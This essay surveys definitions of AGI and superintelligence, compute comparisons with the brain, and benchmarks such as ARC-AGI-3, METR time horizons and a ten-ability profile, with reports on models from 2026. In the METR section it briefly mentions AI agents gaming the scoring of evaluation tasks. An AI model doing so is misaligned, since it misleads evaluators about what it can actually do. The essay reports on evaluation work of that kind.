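# How Far Present AI Is from Superintelligence, and What Comparisons with Brains Can Show

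## What superintelligence means and what distance from it can mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far better than humans at virtually every cognitive task. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts that in 1965 the statistician Irving John Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would rewrite itself, each version better at rewriting than the last. People who try to judge how close AI has come to superintelligence usually rely on what present systems can do, comparisons between computers and brains, and depictions of advanced AI in films and novels. To use any of this evidence, they must first decide what would count as superintelligence, and published definitions differ enough to change the answer.

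### From Bostrom's definition to the Google DeepMind bar

Most discussions start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. He left open what it runs on and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His later definition, which *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes in a list of published definitions, requires an intellect that greatly exceeds humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions require breadth and a wide margin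 over humans, so a chess program that far outplays humans but can do nothing else does not qualify.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more modest notion of a system about as capable as one human across most cognitive tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) turns this notion into a series of levels, rating systems on performance and on generality, which is either narrow or general. A Level 1 (Emerging) system equals an unskilled human or is somewhat better. Level 2 (Competent) requires performance at or above the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill in question, Level 3 (Expert) the 90th, and Level 4 (Exceptional) the 99th. A Level 5 (Superhuman) system outperforms everyone. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a narrow Level 5 system, and the paper's term for a general one is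 artificial superintelligence (ASI). A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so excelling at a few does not raise it. Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of September 2023 at Level 1, although they thought the chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple code.

These levels have several weaknesses. Morris and colleagues published no set of tasks to go with them and declined to specify what share of tasks a system must pass. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees, and they propose five. The percentiles also require good data on human performance, which is scarce. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) reports that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Finally, a system that was only slightly better than the best human at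 everything would reach Level 5 without meeting Bostrom's requirement that it be "much smarter".

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), from a group at Google DeepMind, sets a far higher bar for superintelligence. It defines AGI as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is the Competent level of the ladder. ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It must do so in a tenth of the time or less, and in virtually any field. With 20,000 experts, that means exceeding 200,000 person-years of skilled work within one year.

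The definition specifies the year 2010 because people get more capable as their tools improve, so the standard "better than humans" keeps rising, and because a group of experts with unlimited technology could in principle build an ASI first and let it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which a system counts as ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes no difference to the result. They dropped it, partly because readers might wrongly conclude that people would then have no role. They also concede that a system at expert level in everything, but above it in nothing, would arguably be a superintelligence of some sort. Nobody could stage the contest they describe, so their definition indicates roughly how capable an ASI would be but can't be used to test a system.

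### One month, several verdicts

The choice of definition became a public dispute in September 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman, when asked at the briefing whether this was a formal declaration, said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim to AGI.

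Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, went further and announced that AGI had arrived. He offered no definition, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* noted that he had earlier dismissed the term as effectively meaningless and that his post also promoted Nvidia's processors. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that such announcements confuse the debate and that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions, since high marks on particular tests do not show general competence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a puzzle test that Astra all but completed in one set-up, agreed on that last point. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported the foundation's view that saturating its test does not prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed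 rules.

Much of this dispute is about what "AGI" means. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others present systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. They define it by generality, which they think language models achieved once they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, wants a system that learns and reasons better than a person while reading far less. Morris and colleagues had already placed such definitions on a single scale, with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at Level 1 and the one in OpenAI's Charter at Level 4.

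| Definition | What a system must do | Verdict on the systems of autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Take on an open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Here since about 2023 |
| Competent AGI (Level 2) | Match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones | Disputed; "not yet general enough" for the Google DeepMind group |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | No formal claim from OpenAI |
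| Bach | Learn and reason better than people from less reading | Not yet |
| The Google DeepMind bar for ASI | Beat tens of thousands of experts in virtually every field | Far off in ability |

The last row concerns superintelligence, and the evidence for it is mixed. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark, though this is one user's impression. Genewein and colleagues can list results that seem to show more than speed, including a proof that OpenAI put forward for a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But strong results in mathematics meet the standard for superintelligence in mathematics at most, not in other fields.

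### A scale without a ruler

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed the best known mathematical definition of intelligence. It starts from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

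The Legg-Hutter score adds up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate, and gives simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which never exceeds 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does very well in one fairly complicated environment and badly nearly everywhere else, so it scores below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score.

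This gives a continuous scale from random behaviour to a known maximum, which Genewein and colleagues use to justify not drawing exact lines between AGI and ASI. But nobody can calculate where a system falls on it, because no procedure can compute K for every environment and there are infinitely many environments. Nobody knows where humans fall either, so the scale can't show how far above human level a system is. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score especially high, since much of the brain specialises in handling input from human senses.

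Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to build a usable version. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language of eight symbols, treated each program as an environment, let simple learning agents act in them and averaged the rewards. The choice of language matters, as they acknowledged, because it affects which environments are common. A language built around lists produces more list-like environments and one built around logic produces more rule puzzles, which can change how the agents rank. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many settings but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to give simpler environments more weight. Shane Legg co-wrote the original definition, the 2011 paper, the ladder of levels and *From AGI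 to ASI*, so their agreement is not independent support.

### Three distances

The distance between present AI and superintelligence can mean three different things. The gap in ability is what a superintelligence could do that present systems cannot. The gap in resources is the extra computation, data and energy needed to build and run one. The gap in time is the number of years until someone builds one. Writers often measure one of these gaps and then draw conclusions about another, and most of the errors come from that inference.

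A score for ability is little help in estimating the resources or time still needed. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a framework that put GPT-4 (2023) at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. Both models are now old. The remaining points may not take as many resources or as much time as the earlier ones did, or they may take more, and a score of 100% would mean AGI, which is still short of superintelligence.

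Resources are easier to count, provided one knows what the units are. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. To train a language model, engineers start with random parameters and feed in text. The network assigns probabilities to the next word, a procedure called backpropagation works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the software nudges every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. Trillions of words later the predictions are good. Developers usually add further training, in which the model earns rewards for solving problems. Then they run the model: it answers requests with its parameters fixed, and each new word costs one more pass through the arithmetic. (Bostrom thought in 1998 that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and scaled badly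 beyond that. Today's largest models depend on it.)

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication, and it serves to count a total. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a rate. They differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and running takes about 2. Take an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

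- Training compute: 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Chips that together sustain 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s finish the job in about two weeks.
- Running: 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so 50 tokens a second need 10^13 FLOP/s.

The 6 × 10^24 is a total, so it can't be compared directly with a figure for the brain's operations per second, which is a rate.

The brain's neurons are cells that collect signals from other neurons and fire a brief electrical pulse when those signals add up to enough. The pulse travels to synapses, the junctions through which one neuron signals to another, mostly by releasing chemicals. Some synapses make the receiving cell more likely to fire and others less likely, and much of learning consists of changes in the strength of synapses. Bostrom assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, or 5 × 10^14 synapses in all; later cell counts put the number of neurons nearer 86 billion.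 Because experience alters a synapse's strength, people often liken a synapse to a parameter. The comparison is loose because a parameter is one number, while the effect of signals arriving at a neuron can depend on their exact timing. Bostrom also called backpropagation biologically unrealistic.

His paper also shows how much the three distances can differ. He estimated that matching a human brain would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12, about a 67th of the lower figure. With speeds doubling every 12 to 18 months, he expected machines to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008, and supercomputers did pass it in those years. So on his lower estimate, the gap in the computing power needed to run a human-level mind had closed. The gap in ability had hardly narrowed, and as late as 2023 Morris and colleagues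 still placed the best language models at the lowest level for AI. Bostrom had written that superintelligence needs software as well as hardware, and he allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers would have such machines to themselves.

A large gap in resources can close in a short time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar multiplies by about 1.5 each year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms. If superintelligence needed a thousand times more effective compute than today's systems use, it would be three years away at that rate. If spending stopped growing, it would take nearly five years, and if algorithms also stopped improving, about seventeen. This calculation doesn't show whether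 a thousandfold increase would be enough. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute, which would make progress exponential, or whether each equal step in ability requires multiplying the compute again, which would make it slow.

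## Measuring what present systems can do

To measure what AI systems can do, researchers mostly use benchmarks, a measure called the task time horizon, and a profile that scores a system on ten human cognitive abilities.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and most benchmarks are useful only for a short time. When systems get nearly everything on a benchmark right, researchers call it saturated, and it can no longer separate a good system from a better one. For decades many people treated Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in typed conversation, as a strong test of AGI. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports a 2025 experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with both GPT-4.5 and another person. They picked the AI as the human 73% of the time, though leading models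 of the time still miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

This has happened to the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019), the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. AI systems made little progress on it until late 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began to solve it. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the format but made the rules harder. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) suggests that models were then trained on so many similar puzzles that they needed little fresh reasoning. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers in a grid to the correct ARC colours, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

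ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. Each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and presses a key, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games feature objects that move, collide and pursue goals, but no words, numbers or cultural symbols. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. The scores below come from a private set of 55.

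The foundation's claim that "humans can solve 100% of the environments" means that some people can solve each game without training, though a typical person may not be able to. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the games that at least two of them finished. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck.

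A system's score depends on how its action count compares with that baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so the fifth level of a game counts five times as much as the first. Suppose a system matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2 of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and fails level 5. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 32%, although it completed four of the five levels. Beating the baseline earns a little extra credit on a level, but no game can score above 100%.

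At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reported a complaint that the foundation had designed the scoring to produce low numbers. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, replied that models do well only when people build elaborate software around them, and that the intelligence then belongs to those people.

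This surrounding software is called a harness. It passes each screen to the model, returns the model's move, and determines what the model can remember and which tools it has. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it was allowed to keep its reasoning from one turn to the next and compress long histories. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past that game's first level.

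The difference became much clearer in September with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on the same day. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter used the two features that OpenAI had switched on for Sol.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
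|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, therefore differ in reasoning effort as well as in harness. The harness matters far more, since the adapter beat the best Standard result by 34 points even with no reasoning effort. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain but not a jump to a near-perfect score.

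Astra's Standard score is better for comparing models, while its adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can do when run as its developer intended. Chollet's objection applies more strongly to harnesses built for particular games. One such harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The adapter's features, by contrast, are general and worked across nearly all the private games.

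With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in their actions for longer. But the score counts only moves in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The run in which Astra scored 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses.

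A low score can also leave the cause of failure unclear. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning, since a model receives a grid of numbers and has to recognise shapes in it. The foundation disagrees, because the Duke harness succeeded with the same model and grids. Results on the older ARC puzzles give some support to the perception view. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe a test in which models did much worse after an engineer enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic.

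### METR's task time horizon

The task time horizon measures an AI system's ability by how long the same work takes a person. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The current version, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and checks for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring.

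METR next fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the fit is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which amounts to:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^k

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are even. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives odds of four to one.

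The two horizons can be far apart because the curve is shallow. In February 2026 METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. METR corrected a mistake in its fits the following month, so these numbers are only illustrative. They imply a k of about 0.53, so halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by only 1.44. The chance of success rises from 50% on a 14.5-hour task to 59% on one of about seven hours, and reaching 80% takes nearly four halvings. The shorter horizon is therefore the better guide for someone who needs dependable work, though even at that length the model is expected to fail one time in five. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

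Length is only one part of what makes a task hard, which helps explain the shallow curve. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

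The 2025 paper put the best models' horizon at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 revision and later readings by others suggest a doubling every three to four months since 2024. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above that length.

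This is probably because METR needs plenty of tasks that a model usually completes, and plenty that it usually fails, to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks available, too few hard tasks remain to fix the far end of the curve, and a few successes or failures can move the estimate by many hours. A 40-hour estimate, for example, would mostly be extrapolation. Until METR has longer tasks, a flattening or jump above 16 hours is not good evidence that the pace of AI progress has changed.

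Even below that limit, it is easy to read too much into the horizon. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes, and an agent usually finishes much faster. The human times come from people new to the problem, so METR compares the horizon with what a new hire or freelance contractor could do, not an employee who knows the project. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

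### A profile of ten abilities

Software tasks are a poor measure of hearing or memory. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to cover the whole range of abilities by borrowing from human intelligence testing. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built that theory from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, and the AI framework leaves out six of them, including smell and touch.

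Each ability is worth ten points, and these are the scores behind the 27% and 57% mentioned earlier:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
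| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The thirty-point gain came mostly from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Three abilities didn't improve, including storage (the ability to keep learning from new experience).

The framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and people grade the systems by hand with the best available tests. That makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also approves of fixing the ten abilities in advance, because nobody can later pick the ones a system is good at. But it objects that the definition doesn't say whether prompting may be used to help a system.

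Such details can reverse a result. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no credit for adaptation, which they illustrate with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In this test, the player must use feedback of "right" or "wrong" to infer an unstated sorting rule, then notice when the rule changes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 sorted about 83% of cards correctly in the easier version and worked out all six rules. The two teams probably tested it under different conditions, since Hendrycks and colleagues used its automatic mode, in which software sets how long the model reasons. Adaptation counts for only one point, so crediting it would barely change the total, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat any single score as settled.

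The totals are also old. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the framework's website, and nobody seems to have published a full score for a later model. In October 2025 Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott thought that ordinary engineering would close most of the gaps and that only continual learning needed a breakthrough.

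A total of 57 also doesn't show how uneven GPT-5's abilities are. A system with 5.7 points on every ability would get the same total but, unlike GPT-5, would be mediocre at mathematics and able to remember yesterday's conversation. In an average, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total alone and recommend publishing the score for each ability.

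Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much the assumption matters. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

The s values are the ten scores. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more. The result at p = 0 is defined as the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, both of which are zero if any score is zero. Averaging the results over p from −1 to 1 lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (one point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

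The 24% is no more a natural measure of distance than the 57%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the size of that number affects the result. His geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% when he uses one millionth, but would be about 25% with one ten-thousandth. He points out that his scores resemble the models' results on harder reasoning tests, but percentages on different tests have no common unit, so the resemblance proves little. His calculation is more useful for showing that the same ten scores can support both "more than halfway" and "less than a quarter".

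Newer models also perform unevenly, even within one kind of work. On *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creativity, Claude Opus 4.7 was among the leaders overall, but a version of the older Opus 4.6 led by a wide margin on figurative language. Results also vary with the form of a question. Khoja and Hiscott report that on a visual IQ test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the problems as text rather than pictures, and did better than most people.

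### Where the scales end

All these instruments measure systems against people, so they become less able to distinguish between systems at about the level where superintelligence begins. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is so near the maximum that a system needing a tenth as many actions could hardly score higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also claims 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In the ten-ability profile, full marks represent the abilities of one highly proficient, educated person. The mathematics section goes up to calculus, and GPT-5 already has all ten points, so no later model can score higher there, whatever theorems it proves.

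The time horizon looks more open-ended because hours have no upper limit, but extending its trend can't show when AI will reach the Google DeepMind bar for superintelligence. At four months per doubling, a 16-hour horizon would reach ten years of full-time work, or about 20,000 hours, in less than four years. That horizon would still compare a system with one expert working alone, while the bar requires a system to beat tens of thousands of experts working together. METR also excludes large jobs that people could split into independent pieces, so extra workers don't add hours to the scale. Tasks that no human can complete can't be placed on the scale, because it is based on human completion times.

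A direct test would give an AI system and a team of experts the same problem under the same conditions. None of these instruments does that. METR times individual contractors, ARC Prize tests individual members of the public, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude the combined knowledge of many experts. A rough substitute is to see whether a system can solve problems that a whole field has failed to solve, possibly over decades. But nobody knows how many people seriously tried to solve them, and a developer who announces ten solutions may have attempted a thousand problems.

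### Two readings of the same record

*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports an argument that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made in November 2026 that intelligence is no longer the obstacle. By his account, OpenAI's o3 began solving the hardest problems in a leading American school mathematics competition in December 2024. These problems demand more intellectual ability than most engineers or business people use at work, but models still could not do those people's jobs because they lacked specialist knowledge, context and practical execution. Two years of work on these shortcomings produced capable agents for coding and cybersecurity. Wang sees a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians are still checking, as a sign that models will be clever enough for AI research too. He says the remaining work is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

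Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, also expects superintelligence soon, perhaps in a year to 18 months. But NDTV reports that he called present abilities "spiky" and said AI is already superintelligent in many ways in mathematics but falls short in aspects of common sense. He thought it mattered more whether a system could combine the skills it needs to act strategically and independently.

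Others deny that high scores show general intelligence. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* repeats his judgement that deep learning has produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence", because they fit patterns without understanding cause and effect. Pearl wrote this in a book published a year after the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He therefore could not have been judging systems like Astra, which worked out the causal rules of unfamiliar games by acting in them.

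In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models can automate work only where they already know enough about the field and their answers can be checked exactly. People can reason about things they know little about, so the foundation concludes that the models still lack general intelligence.

Wang and the foundation agree that a model needs specialist preparation before it does well in a new field. Wang treats this preparation as engineering that remains once the problem of intelligence is solved. The foundation defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it counts the need for extensive preparation as a lack of intelligence.

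Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken the foundation's case, since they show efficient learning in games that the model had not seen before. The case still has some force because the games are closed worlds. Wang infers from success on the hardest problems that a model can handle less demanding ones, but the uneven profiles show that this inference often fails. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none in visual reasoning, which includes tasks such as mentally rotating a shape. Later models may have closed that gap, but each gap needs its own test. Mathematics also has an advantage over most fields, because a proof can be checked without an experiment.

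Testing models in an unfamiliar field with little data and no automatic grader could help decide between the two views. If models needed about as much experience there as a capable person does, that would lend a good deal of support to Wang's reading. ARC Prize is now exploring how to test open-ended innovation, which is closer to that question than another set of closed puzzles would be.

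## Learning after training, memory and the need for data

People who doubt that superintelligence is near often name something that present systems lack, such as memory, learning or creativity. They may be right about the lack and still be wrong about the distance. Five questions help to check such a claim:

1. What could a system with this capacity do that a system without it can't? Nobody can test "it doesn't really learn", but anyone can test "on Friday it repeats a mistake that I corrected on Monday".
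2. Does superintelligence need the capacity, or would it only make a system more like a person? People need sleep to remember well, but a machine may not.
3. Has anyone run a controlled test, which changes one thing and holds the rest constant?
4. Does a workaround give the same result, and does it still do so when the task lasts for months?
5. Is the gap closing, and how recent is the evidence?

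A missing capacity is strong evidence that AI is far from superintelligence only if superintelligence needs that capacity, tests confirm that AI lacks it, no workaround replaces it and the gap isn't closing quickly. Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment, is a good example to check against these conditions. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, researchers often put it first when they list what AI still lacks.

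### What continual learning would let a system do

The ten-ability profile includes concrete tests of long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a system can name a person it met yesterday, recount the main conflict in a film from last weekend, or format a balance sheet to a standard that came up earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part.

Most of these tests measure recall, which is only part of the capacity. The essay *Continual Learning* distinguishes storing experiences from learning from them. Its example of missing memory is a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. A good logbook would solve that problem, but the robot would learn from its experience only if it noticed that a fern kept drooping and began to water it more often.

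Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, gave the best-known argument that learning after training matters, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He observes that a worker does a hundred things a day that call for judgement and for knowledge picked up on the job. These tasks differ between people, and from day to day for the same person. He concludes that no set of skills fixed in advance can automate even one job.

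One of Patel's examples is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel doesn't dispute that, but argues that building a training system for one laboratory's slides, and then another for its next small task, costs more than it saves, whereas a person needs only a little explanation. He also cites as evidence that AI companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use web browsers and Excel, which would be a waste of money if the models were soon going to learn such things at work.

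One objection is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for skills such as using a browser, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. He is more dismissive of the idea that companies can build an automated AI researcher to solve continual learning, since that researcher would itself lack a child's ability to learn. A reader reasonably replies in a comment under the essay that the automated researcher only has to speed up ordinary research, by writing code and analysing experiments, and could then compress five to fifteen years of remaining work into one to three. Whether that is right depends on how much of AI research needs continual learning, which nobody has measured.

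Patel's argument is about jobs, so it doesn't apply directly to superintelligence. A system could be far better than any mathematician and still be useless as an office manager. But superintelligence has to cover virtually every field, and to meet Google DeepMind's standard, a system would have to build on its own results for months. It would therefore need some way to accumulate what it finds out, though not necessarily the way humans do.

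Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks existing methods will be enough. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* he argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the present course of AI progress. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes his expectation that larger systems will end up with something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". The same article quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who says that language models could transform the world without continual learning. He may well be right, but the models wouldn't have to be superintelligent to do that.

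### Weights, context and notes

A deployed model's parameters, or weights, stay fixed during a chat, so telling the model it did well does not change them. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that providers update deployed models centrally, every few weeks or months.

Products lack continual learning partly for practical reasons. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the file its developer ships, points out that benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one set of weights. An ordinary update to those weights puts them all in doubt. It could also let malicious users teach the model to misbehave. The absence of continual learning in products is therefore partly a choice, and it makes the technical limits look greater than they are.

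The model can still use new information by reading it. Its context window is the text it can take into account at once, including the conversation, any documents and its own earlier work. If a user states a rule at the start of a chat, the model can follow it throughout without any change to its weights. Transformer gives the window of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro as roughly 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second would fill it in 11 hours. Long contexts also take a lot of computation. In the standard design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text means about four times as many comparisons. Hendrycks and colleagues call reliance on long contexts a "capability contortion", in which a strength hides a weakness, and say it fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

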